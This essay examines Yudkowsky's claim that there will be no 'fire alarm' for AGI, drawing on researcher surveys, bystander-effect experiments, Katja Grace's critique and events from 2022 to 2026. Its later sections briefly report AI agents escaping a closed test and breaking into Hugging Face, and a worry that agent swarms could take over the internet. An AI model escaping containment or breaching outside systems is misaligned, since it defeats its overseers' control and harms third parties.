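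Aird objects that this was a secret wartime project, whereas AI companies publish a lot. Kokotajlo replies that what matters is how open they are when AGI is close. OpenAI's proof about fluid flow gives his reply some support, because it came from a model that outsiders couldn't use.

A commenter called Sarah thought the absence of published signs counted against a secret AGI. Her more direct reason for doubt was that new machine-learning papers disappointed her about as often as they impressed her, which she wouldn't have expected if secret laboratories had been far ahead. This is reasonable evidence against a large hidden lead in 2017, but Yudkowsky's argument requires only a much smaller one. If the leading project is one year ahead of what it publishes, outsiders will learn of the last step a year late, however carefully they read.

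He also thinks that researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work is with this year's tools. He asked people on Twitter how many years it took before one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. Researchers at the frontier will never notice this progress, because companies pay them to do whatever is still difficult. This is a good reason not to treat the difficulty of current research as a sign that AGI is far away. The argument is less helpful if AGI needs a new idea, since better tools make known methods easier but don't guarantee that anyone will discover a new one.

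According to Yudkowsky, leading researchers had in effect already published what would convince them that AGI was near:

- They can see how to build it with the tools they have.
- Their own work no longer feels difficult.
- AI impresses them with its intelligence in ways that still seem magical, for example in conversation.

He thought an AI meeting the last of these would already be an AGI. After ChatGPT appeared, a reader said it seemed pretty smart in conversation and asked whether that made it an AGI. Hardly anyone thought so, so Yudkowsky was probably wrong about how much this test required. But he was right that passing it wouldn't settle the matter. In the largest survey of AI researchers, taken a year after ChatGPT's release, the combined forecast still put AGI more than twenty years away.

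### Surveys of AI researchers

Yudkowsky bluntly claims that most people who call AGI distant have no model of future progress at all. He cites the conference panel's hesitation when he asked what AI would be unable to do in two years, and a survey with a strange result.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. They asked most of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years. They asked the rest when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 122 years. (Yudkowsky gives the figures as 44 and 121.) The two dates should be close together because occupations consist largely of tasks. The inconsistency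 is between the two groups' forecasts, since each person answered only one of the questions.

Yudkowsky thinks this happens when people have to estimate something they can't estimate and know which answer sounds respectable. A commenter called Scott offered a less damning explanation. The people who answered about occupations had first given dates for four particular jobs, and then for a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, which another commenter confirmed. Someone who has just predicted that one job will be automated in eighty years will naturally give a later date for all jobs. Scott added that the result was still strong evidence that the respondents hadn't thought about it for five minutes.

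Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated both questions with 2,778 researchers in 2023. The gap had not gone away:

| Year of survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues wrote that they didn't know the cause. They thought the earlier questions about particular jobs might be responsible, or that people might picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. The answers also depended on the form of the question. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% date for all tasks 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for given years put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points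 out that the published dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, which gave 2060 for a milestone nearly identical to "all tasks". The date therefore barely changed over six years, then moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

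Experts still disagree by decades. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares several forecasts from this year. A panel of experts and superforecasters gave a median forecast of 2050 for AI that beats top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel answered in April and May, before the summer's advances. In October, the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted AGI in 2027, without defining the term. By November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, was reporting that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive the following year.

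The charge that forecasters have no models is less fair now than in 2017, because Kokotajlo and colleagues publish a model and revise it every few months. But as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes, experts can't have a track record of predicting an event that has never happened.

### Why waiting might mean never acting

Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell to argue that if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, we would start preparing at once. He argues that anyone who preferred to wait should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and how long before the landing to start, and that someone without a schedule is just procrastinating.

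One commenter objected that we can't be sure AGI is coming at all, whereas the astronomers have seen the alien ship. This weakens the comparison but doesn't defeat it, because a 50% chance that aliens were coming would still be a good reason to start preparing. Not knowing when they would arrive makes waiting riskier, since they might land in five years.

Yudkowsky also saw people put things off when he was raising money for his research institute. Those who gave one year tended to give the next, while those who planned to give "next year" were quite often still planning to a year later. He suggests a test for people who feel too uncertain to act. They imagine that they give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, that everyone else does too, and that everyone agrees on what to do about it. If they would then feel comfortable acting, their hesitation was about other people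 rather than the date.

He expects institutions to do no better, because of what he calls the law of continued failure. If a country is careless enough to protect every bank account with the same kind of nine-digit password, he argues, it won't become competent after thieves steal a hundred million of those passwords. A country that could respond well to the theft would already have fixed the problem.

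This is too strong as a general law. For years, regulators let passenger ships sail with too few lifeboats, but less than two years after the *Titanic* sank in 1912, governments agreed on a treaty that required enough for everyone. This shows that institutions can learn from a disaster nobody can explain away, but it does not show that they will respond to a disputable sign that one is coming.

Katja Grace, who led the surveys, makes the most important objection to the second conclusion. Grace (2021) doubts that people are waiting for a fire alarm, or need one. People usually deal with a danger as evidence builds up, discussion spreads and a few of them risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to join. She agrees that embarrassment slows everyone's response, and isn't sure that this process will be fast enough for AI. But she argues that it doesn't paralyse people,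 who can choose to act at any point.

The history of the bomb supports her. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be cautious in 1939, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would work and taking precautions. Without waiting for Fermi to agree, Szilard helped persuade Albert Einstein that summer to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt. The government responded by setting up a committee, which began by providing $6,000. The response was small and slow, but it came three years before the first reactor.

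Something similar may be happening with AI. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, although experts still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

Another objection is that the same reasoning would have justified action in 1960. Nobody then could rule out a sudden breakthrough, and no alarm would have sounded, yet AGI was more than six decades away. A defender can reply that the argument would have required very little work in 1960. Yudkowsky tells people who plan to work on safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they can, and to publish it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener did roughly that in 1960. In a warning in *Science* that took very little effort and is still quoted,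 he wrote that we had better be sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want.

The lack of a fire alarm is a reason not to wait for one, but it doesn't show how much to do now. A billion dollars spent on AI safety in 1960, for example, would mostly have been wasted, because nobody knew what kind of system they were trying to make safe. Deciding how much to do now requires a rough probability that AGI will come soon and some idea of which work would help. Yudkowsky listed papers describing work that people could already do, but he gave no probability.

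### Whether anything could prove him wrong

The claim that no alarm will ring is falsifiable in principle. If nearly all leading researchers and governments agreed that AGI was a few years away and acted on it, and AGI then arrived when they expected, Yudkowsky would have been wrong. But he also wrote that any general panic would be a coincidence, based on terrible reasoning, and a defender could use that to dismiss almost any alarm. To test the claim, someone would have to say beforehand how many people must agree and what they must do.

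One of Yudkowsky's smaller predictions is easier to check. He expected that prestigious heads of AI laboratories would still be ridiculing fears of extinction when AGI was almost finished. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This is only weak evidence against his picture of the last years before AGI, because he had warned that nobody could predict the details.

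Critics have also called Yudkowsky's wider views unfalsifiable. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, complained that he and Nate Soares treat every new observation as compatible with the theory in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. S.K. reposted the complaint and replied that the good behaviour of current models is a poor test, because none of them could yet survive without people. That dispute is about whether advanced AI would be dangerous, and Yudkowsky could be wrong about that but still right that nobody will agree on when AGI is coming.

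The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has since said a little more about dates. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's staff write that they would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. This range is wide, like the "could be tomorrow, could be decades" that Yudkowsky recommended in 2017, but they now doubt that such AI is many decades away. They want governments to respond quickly without waiting for a narrower estimate.

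## What experiments show about smoke, alarms and groups

Yudkowsky's claim that people won't act on a sign they can explain away rests mainly on one experiment, which Latané and Darley (1968) describe in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They invited 58 male students to an interview about life at an urban university and had them fill in a questionnaire while they waited. After a few minutes, the psychologists began puffing white smoke into the room through a small vent in the wall. They watched through one-way glass until someone left to report the smoke or six minutes had passed since a student first noticed it. By the end of the six minutes, the smoke was thick enough to make it hard to see.

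| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students, none of them actors | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

The groups of three did worse than their reporting rate suggests, because each group had three people who could report the smoke. If each student had been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone would have done so in over 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups is a small sample, and the true share of groups in which someone reports the smoke could plausibly be from about 9% to 76%, but even the top of that range is far below 98%. Only one of the 24 students in these groups reported the smoke in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant.

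Afterwards, the students who had stayed said they weren't sure what the smoke was, but all had decided it wasn't a fire. They suggested steam, vapour from the air conditioning and artificial smog. Two students, from different groups, thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly, and they didn't seem bothered by the idea. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room, although the presence of others had strongly affected what they did.

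### Embarrassment or reassurance

The students may have suspected a fire but stayed because they didn't want to look foolish. Or they may have concluded from the others' calm that there was no fire.

Latané and Darley favoured the explanation that the students felt reassured and stayed because they had come to believe that nothing was wrong. Their reason was that the students didn't describe themselves as bravely sitting through a fire. Embarrassment still plays a part in this account, since people try to look calm in public and so mislead one another.

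Yudkowsky's argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* relies more on embarrassment. He argues that people mistake their fear of looking foolish for doubt about the fire. His evidence is that they readily leave when an alarm rings, though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. If people stayed only because they doubted there was a fire, stronger evidence would make them leave, and they wouldn't need a signal that leaving was acceptable.

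The interviews suggest that students stayed because they felt reassured, but this evidence isn't conclusive. Students who misjudged how much the others had influenced them could also have misjudged why they stayed.

It can be reasonable to be reassured by other people's calm. Suppose you think smoke is equally likely to come from a fire or something harmless, and that a person would sit still 25% of the time if there were a fire and 80% of the time if there weren't. If two people independently decide to sit still, your estimate of the chance of a fire should fall from 50% to about 9%. But if they are sitting still because they are watching you and each other, their calm is almost worthless as evidence, and your estimate should stay close to 50%. In pluralistic ignorance, people treat this second-hand calm as if it were independent.

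In a 1973 experiment by Darley, Allan Teger and Lawrence Lewis, participants heard what sounded like a workman having an accident in the next room. Of the people who were alone, 90% responded. Someone responded in 80% of the pairs who sat face to face, but in only 20% of the pairs who sat back to back. This counts against fear of looking foolish as the main obstacle, because a partner who could see you should have made that fear worse. More likely, people who faced each other saw each other startle at the noise and realised that they had both heard something serious. This fits the idea that people misread each other's calm, but it also suggests that a startled look can sometimes alert people as an alarm would.

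There is also some evidence that embarrassment stops people in groups from acting. *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior* reports that people who had been drinking helped faster when others were present, as you would expect if alcohol made them care less about what others thought of them. But alcohol affects judgement in many other ways, so the result may have a different cause.

Grace (2021) doubts that the embarrassment is specifically about fear. She thinks she would find it almost as hard to leave a quiet group if hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window. Walking out may look like a bid for everyone to follow, which is painful if nobody does. She suggests imagining that you tell the group you're going outside because you're unreasonably cautious. That should make leaving harder if you're afraid of looking scared, and easier if you're afraid of seeming to give orders. She intuitively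 expects that leaving would be easier.

In another experiment from 1968, Darley and Latané put students in separate rooms and let them hear, over an intercom, another student apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could. Reassurance from others' calm and embarrassment at being seen to panic don't explain the difference, because the students couldn't see one another. Darley and Latané proposed that each student felt less responsible because somebody else might help. Common knowledge wouldn't fix this, since everyone can know that everyone is worried about AI and still leave the work to someone else.

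### Later studies of bystanders

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. It confirmed that a person is less likely to help when others are present, but found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Fischer had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment, described by the British Psychological Society, in which participants saw a man start to attack a woman in a scene the researchers had staged. When the man was small, 50% of the participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%.

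Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly than a less dangerous one. If so, the presence of other people matters most when people can't tell what is happening. That is a problem for warnings about AI, which look much more like smoke from a vent than like a large man attacking someone.

Studies of real emergencies are more encouraging. *Would I be helped* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander did something to help in nine out of ten conflicts, and help was more likely when more people were present. According to Medical Xpress (2019), the researchers suggested that people respond to any sign that a conflict needs someone to step in, and that the level of danger matters less. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage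 reveals that bystanders intervene* notes that the cameras covered areas full of bars and restaurants, so some of the bystanders had probably been drinking.

These findings conflict with the smoke experiment less than they seem to, because a crowd can produce a helper even when each person in it is very reluctant to act. Three of the 24 students in the groups of three (12.5%) reported the smoke. If twenty people watched a fight and each had a 12.5% chance of stepping in, independently of the others, someone would step in 93% of the time.

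One helper may be enough to report smoke, but one person who speaks up about AI can't write a treaty or make competing companies slow down. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* points out that a high rate of intervention by bystanders doesn't explain why some interventions work and others fail. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology* reviews evidence that bystanders calm a fight more successfully when there are more of them and they coordinate. Coordination is the hard part for AI, and data on how often people intervene doesn't measure it.

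### What fire alarms do

One of Grace's objections is that literal fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky describes, because many people ignore them. She found a month's worth of tweets from people doing so in an airport, a hospital and their own homes. One person was in a meeting with visitors from the town fire marshal's office and had to persuade the group to leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. The psychologist who ran it told Grace that the participants were real, but he never wrote up the results.

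She also cites the fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979, which killed ten people, all in the restaurant. The evacuation expert Ed Galea has said that diners who had paid for their meals thought they had time to finish them, although they could see the smoke and hear the alarms. Grace acknowledges that the alarm may have come too late for some of them.

Tweets and one film are weak evidence of how often people ignore alarms, especially as many of the alarms were probably drills or faults. Better evidence is hard to get because, as *An Experimental Test Proposal to Study Human Behaviour in Fires* (de Lama, González-Gaya and Sánchez-Lite, 2020) points out, fire drills can't show how people behave in a real emergency. The existing research mostly supports Grace. Around 1990, Guylène Proulx and Jonathan Sime tested different warnings in a metro station in Newcastle. A bell alone had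 little effect, but clear instructions from staff or over loudspeakers got passengers to leave.

Yudkowsky can't be right that an alarm makes it common knowledge that there is a fire, Grace argues, because he says himself that there usually isn't one. It might instead create common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. But everyone knows that people sometimes ignore alarms, so hearing one doesn't assure you that everyone else thinks it is time to go. She thinks alarms get people out in several other ways:

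- They wake people who are asleep, or reach people who haven't seen any smoke.
- They give a cautious person evidence to point to that doesn't depend on their own judgement.
- They bring in an authority, such as a university or the fire brigade, that will make trouble for anyone who stays.
- They are so loud that even someone who isn't worried wants to leave.
- They hold people to an earlier promise, if someone said beforehand that they would leave when the alarm rang.

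She guesses that waking or alerting people who don't yet know about the fire is a large part of it. Most of the other mechanisms help by giving people a reason to leave that doesn't make them look frightened. She predicts that putting free beer outside would help too.

Common knowledge probably matters more than Grace allows. When a university orders everyone out of a building, each student knows that the others have heard the order and have to obey it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that alarms work because schools have drilled people to respond since childhood. Drills also let everyone know what everyone else will do. People arrange authority and training in advance, so if these make alarms work, society could create an alarm for AI instead of waiting for a piece of AI news to act as one.

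### How societies become worried

Grace also looks at dangers that societies have acted on, and finds hardly any alarms. In the early 1970s a few biologists began to worry about experiments that moved genes between organisms. Scientists paused some of this work in 1974 and agreed on safety rules the next year at a conference in Asilomar, California. There had been no accident, and some scientists objected until the end. Asilomar is probably her best example, although the field was small enough for many of its leaders to meet in one place, and no company had billions of dollars at stake.

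Her example of the ozone layer is weaker. The closest thing to an alarm that she found was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which strongly supported the theory that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans, were destroying ozone. Several countries later banned some uses of CFCs. She doesn't mention the most obvious candidate, the hole that British scientists reported over Antarctica in May 1985. Governments had already signed a general treaty on ozone that March, which supports her argument, but they didn't agree to binding cuts until 1987, when the hole was widely known.

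Her list also includes climate change, Covid and nuclear weapons. The bombing of Hiroshima was about as clear as a sign can be, yet Japan hadn't surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later. People can agree that something terrible has happened and still disagree about what to do.

In Grace's account, concern usually builds through conversation. Someone asks casually whether anyone else can smell something. Another person sniffs and says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. At each step people adjust how worried they are and how much worry they dare to show. Conversation can also keep concern from building. Grace was once with colleagues in a foreign city when they heard an extremely loud bang. They traded jokes about bombs and changed the subject, while she secretly looked it up on her phone.

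This process can be fragile. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd in which each person joins in once enough others have. Suppose ten people are in a smoky room. The first will leave regardless, the second will leave once one person has gone, the third once two have gone, and so on, so all ten leave. Now suppose the second person needs to see two people go instead of one. The first person leaves and the other nine stay, although the group is almost as worried as before.

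So a small, well-placed intervention can matter a great deal, and Grace lists several. People could discuss a danger in pairs before discussing it in a large group. Someone who isn't easily embarrassed could speak first, and researchers could publish surveys that a worried person can cite. Organisations could write cautious rules well before an emergency, when nobody looks scared for proposing them, and give someone the authority to enforce them. She also suggests deliberately building an alarm, which is the idea behind Firebell, a project she started in 2026.

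Grace suggests that people on their own may be too jumpy, rather than groups too calm, since the smoke was harmless and the students who stayed were right. Many people also worry loudly about dangers for which there is almost no evidence, especially when their political side shares the worry. This is a fair warning against assuming that more fear is always better, but it is less convincing about the smoke experiment, because the students had no good way of knowing that the smoke was harmless.

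The main reply to Grace is that she has proved Yudkowsky's point. If most dangers come without an alarm, societies usually have to manage without common knowledge, and that is a reason to worry. A reader who made this argument cited Covid, climate change, Chernobyl and the space shuttle *Challenger* as evidence that societies manage badly.

The reply is right that the rarity of alarms is not reassuring, but its examples don't show that a missing alarm caused the failures. The night before *Challenger* exploded, engineers advised against launching in the cold, and managers overruled them. At Chernobyl, the Soviet authorities had hidden a serious flaw in the reactor's design from the operators. Countries have been slow to act on climate change partly because each would like the others to pay for it. Grace's examples show that societies can act without an alarm, but she picked them from memory,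 so they don't show how often societies act in time.

### How much of Yudkowsky's argument survives

Even if Grace is right, Yudkowsky could still be right that nothing short of a working AGI will be a fire alarm. She says she is agnostic about that. But the lack of an alarm would matter less, because most other dangers don't have one either.

A modest version of his psychological claim also holds up. People are slower to act on a danger they can't interpret when others are around, and they often don't notice that the others are the reason. Someone who feels relaxed about AI, and whose colleagues all seem relaxed, should therefore give that feeling less weight than it seems to deserve. This is true whether people hold back because they fear embarrassment or because the calm of others reassures them.

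If concern can build gradually, the argument is wrong to claim that people who don't act now are waiting for an alarm, and so will act too late or never.

Concern could still build too slowly. If AGI is fifteen years away and making it safe takes ten years of work, that work must start within five years, so a society that needs eight years to become worried will be too late. Despite her criticism of Yudkowsky, Grace writes in a footnote that she expects people to act together on AI later than she would like, and suspects that it will be too late.

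## Events since 2017 that were called alarms

Yudkowsky's claim that there will be no fire alarm for AGI is also a forecast, and people have called several events since 2017 alarms. We can test the forecast by asking, for each event, what happened, who took it as a sign that AGI was near, whether that belief became common knowledge, and whether anyone acted on it.

Some of these events were milestones, such as a new model or a proof. Others were closer to warning shots, which show a danger without showing that AGI is near. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. This was evidence of weak safeguards but not of when AGI would arrive. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* says a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could be a fire alarm if people widely agreed beforehand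 that human-level reasoning would soon follow. There was no such agreement when AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025, so the result did not serve as a fire alarm.

People also wrote letters and resigned, saying what they already believed. These acts are weak evidence about AI, but they let people learn that a thousand colleagues share their private worry, whereas the students in the smoky room didn't know that the others were worried too.

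### A call withdrawn within days

In early April 2022, Google announced PaLM, its largest language model at the time, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which generated images from written descriptions. A user of the forum LessWrong responded with *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). (EA is effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the work on AI safety.) The user put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years above 30%, and wanted the movement to start persuading AI researchers to support limits on computing power. The user also argued that nobody could lose credibility by raising a false alarm, because the effects of AI would soon be obvious anyway.

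Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) brought the call to readers outside LessWrong. On 10 April the user withdrew the call without changing the forecast, apologised for being rash, and suggested that readers adjust their view of the user's opinions accordingly.

The person who spoke first ended up apologising, roughly as Yudkowsky's account predicts. But the people who replied weren't hiding their fear. One said the week's progress was upsetting, and another had cut their own estimate from several decades to between 2 and 15 years. They mostly objected that there was no plan. One feared that the movement would use up its influence for nothing, and another that governments would rush out poorly targeted bans to show that they were doing something. Everyone knows to leave the building when a fire alarm rings, but people had not agreed on how to respond to this alarm.

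The forecast could still turn out to be right, since its seven years end in April 2029.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the letters of 2023

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, convinced far more people that something had changed. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. In May 2023 he announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His new guess was 5 to 20 years.

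About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who was then setting up his own AI company. No leading laboratory paused. In May, the heads of three of them signed the statement about the risk of extinction, but it didn't commit them to anything.

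In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared at Bletchley Park in England that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test new models. President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety results with the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

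All this happened without any agreement that AGI was near. The combined forecast of AI researchers that autumn still put the chance of AGI by 2047 at only 50%. The events of 2023 therefore fit Grace's account, in which concern spreads and leads to some action without an alarm, better than Yudkowsky's.

The Pew Research Center regularly asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, 38% were more concerned. That rose to 52% by August 2023, then was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, although AI improved greatly in those two years. Concern seems to have jumped once, around the time ordinary people could first try a good chatbot, and then stayed about the same as new models came out.

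Pew's question also covers worries about jobs, privacy and faked pictures, so it doesn't show how many people think AGI is near. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race, and that 69% supported a six-month pause. The companies didn't pause, so the obstacle can't have been that too few people thought a pause was reasonable.

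Researchers later seem to have become more supportive of slowing AI. In the 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, about 35% wanted AI progress to be slower and about 38% wanted it to be faster. In the 2026 survey that Sandle reported, more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, but the gap is large enough that some of it probably reflects a real change in opinion.

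### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that went unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic let selected organisations use it to fix their own software.

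Axios credits the announcement with pushing the Trump administration, which had mostly resisted regulating AI, into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. In early August the government introduced voluntary pre-release security reviews for advanced models. Officials were reacting to hacking, a danger they already understood and could act on without believing anything about AGI.

The sign was also open to dispute. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. Two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. The disputed sign still changed government policy within four months, which is hard to explain if Yudkowsky's argument is right. A defender of the argument could reply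 that voluntary reviews are a very small change.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then move too fast for anyone to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

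John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. This is similar to the purpose Yudkowsky gives a fire alarm. The list of signatories suited that purpose because it included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement.

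Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired the letter's wording because people could sign without believing that a slowdown was needed now or agreeing on how bad the danger was. This also makes a signature weaker evidence of what the person believes. Nate Soares of MIRI complained of "softpedaling". He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that a bridge would be closed immediately if engineers disagreed like that about it.

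Mowshowitz also quotes a count of signatures by company, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages probably understate support among researchers, since the companies also employ lawyers and salespeople. Senior staff were much more likely to have signed, so employees could learn more from the list about their bosses' views than about their peers'.

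Mowshowitz titled that week's policy newsletter, *AI #179 Part 2*, "Hearing The Fire Alarm". It describes two new bills in Congress, one of which would require companies to be able to shut their models down. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called the employees' petition "very important" but told reporters that he wouldn't use the word "deceleration". OpenAI also signed a letter that week supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can then switch off. Supporting such models is hard to reconcile with wanting a reliable way to slow AI down, so a company's signature is weak evidence of what it will do.

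### Coxon's resignation and the heads of the laboratories

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". (Alignment means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards.) Results inside OpenAI had led him to expect that progress could continue until AI was improving itself. The same day, Sloan (2026) wrote in *Pacing consensus* of being struck by how much of the industry agreed on the need to slow down.

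Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

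Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thought Coxon's warning was the first about AI to become truly mainstream, partly because the Hugging Face incident had given people something concrete to fear. A friend of hers who covers arts and culture asked her what to do about the coming AI apocalypse. Forlini complained that Coxon hadn't said, and that he had offered no documents, no examples of negligence and no proposals for new laws. This is a fair criticism of a whistleblower, but less so of an alarm, which can warn people without providing evidence. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, revealed that Coxon had also given up his Anthropic shares to leave, which made it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing.

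On Saturday 12 September, the heads of the laboratories joined in (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). At 10 a.m. Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must slow down. His most urgent worry was that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. At 11 a.m. Musk, who had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown that year, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct.

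The political response was much cooler. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know that their calls for a slowdown were a bid for regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop". Asked about a slowdown the next day, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that "won't happen", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. His Treasury secretary had already said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. Amodei partly agreed, writing that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

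By mid-September, everyone in the industry knew that its leaders were worried, and knew that everyone else knew. The belief that the danger was urgent had not spread to the White House in the same way.

In October, Anthropic let six people from METR work inside the company with nearly the access of employees, as Amodei had promised to do for outside evaluators. OpenAI announced similar agreements with four organisations in November. Both companies also released stronger models that month. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had slowed down, because they didn't know what would have been released otherwise, but nobody could identify a model that was still unreleased because of the September promises.

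### The White House Accord

On 29 September, sixteen days after Trump dismissed the fears, he and the AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies have agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Auditors may find out whether a company follows its own rules, but hiring them doesn't slow AI development.

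The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, and an executive order issued the same day as the Accord directed federal agencies to do the same, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). A government notice about super intelligence could therefore concern any AI system, including a spam filter, and the Accord's title is not an official admission that superintelligence is close.

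It is hard to say how much the September warnings contributed, because the administration had been moving towards some oversight since April. But the president thought the fears were baseless and still decided that it was worth signing something.

### Mathematics in the autumn

The strongest milestones came in the same months. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came in September, and the company released hundreds more AI-generated results on 6 October. In November, mathematicians used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had probably been the most famous open problem in mathematics.

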